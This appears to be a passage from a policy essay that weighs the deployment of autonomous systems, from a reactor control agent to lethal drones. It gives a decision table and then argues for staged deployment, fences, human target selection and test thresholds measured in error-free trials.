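| Reactor agent | At most one dangerous error a year, from trials | Yes, if the trip, valve and monitor are truly separate | Four minutes | The existing controller | Deploy in stages; wait if the trip shares the agent's thermometer |
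| Factory humanoid | Little public evidence | A fence and a gate switch | Very little for someone beside it | People or ordinary robots | Restrict it to a fenced area and assessed tasks |
| Ship's gun | Only until the enemy changes tactics | Partial, such as stops and no-fire zones | A few seconds | A crew too slow to aim at each missile | Restrict it to open sea, clear of civilian traffic |
| Drone that selects people to attack | No | None once it strikes | Little or none | A person who chooses each target | Wait |

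A robotaxi company without a safety record like Waymo's would fall under the third row of the decision rules. It could run a small fleet with trained supervisors on quiet streets until it had built one.

A humanoid robot needs a safety fence for longer than an ordinary robot arm might, because it could fall on someone when it loses power. Before people share a floor with it, the robot needs a way to stop without falling, and its makers need to measure how often that stop fails. A good record at sorting parts would not show whether the robot can stop this way or how reliably.

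The gun's entry assumes conventional software. If a language model chose the targets, Cummings's remaining objections would apply and the gun's deployment should wait as well. Some commanders would dispute the drone's entry, since jamming can cut the link to a pilot and leave soldiers exposed. But they could use a partly autonomous drone instead. Ukraine's attack drones can already finish an attack despite jamming, and a person still chooses the target.

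A decision to wait should also specify what would end the wait, or it becomes a permanent ban that nobody has openly argued for. An army could hold the drone to the same limit as the ship's gun, one wrong target in 1,000 engagements, and test it with actors playing civilians, fighters and people trying to surrender. This would require 3,000 trials without an error, which would be slow and expensive, but the army would have no basis for claiming that error rate without them.
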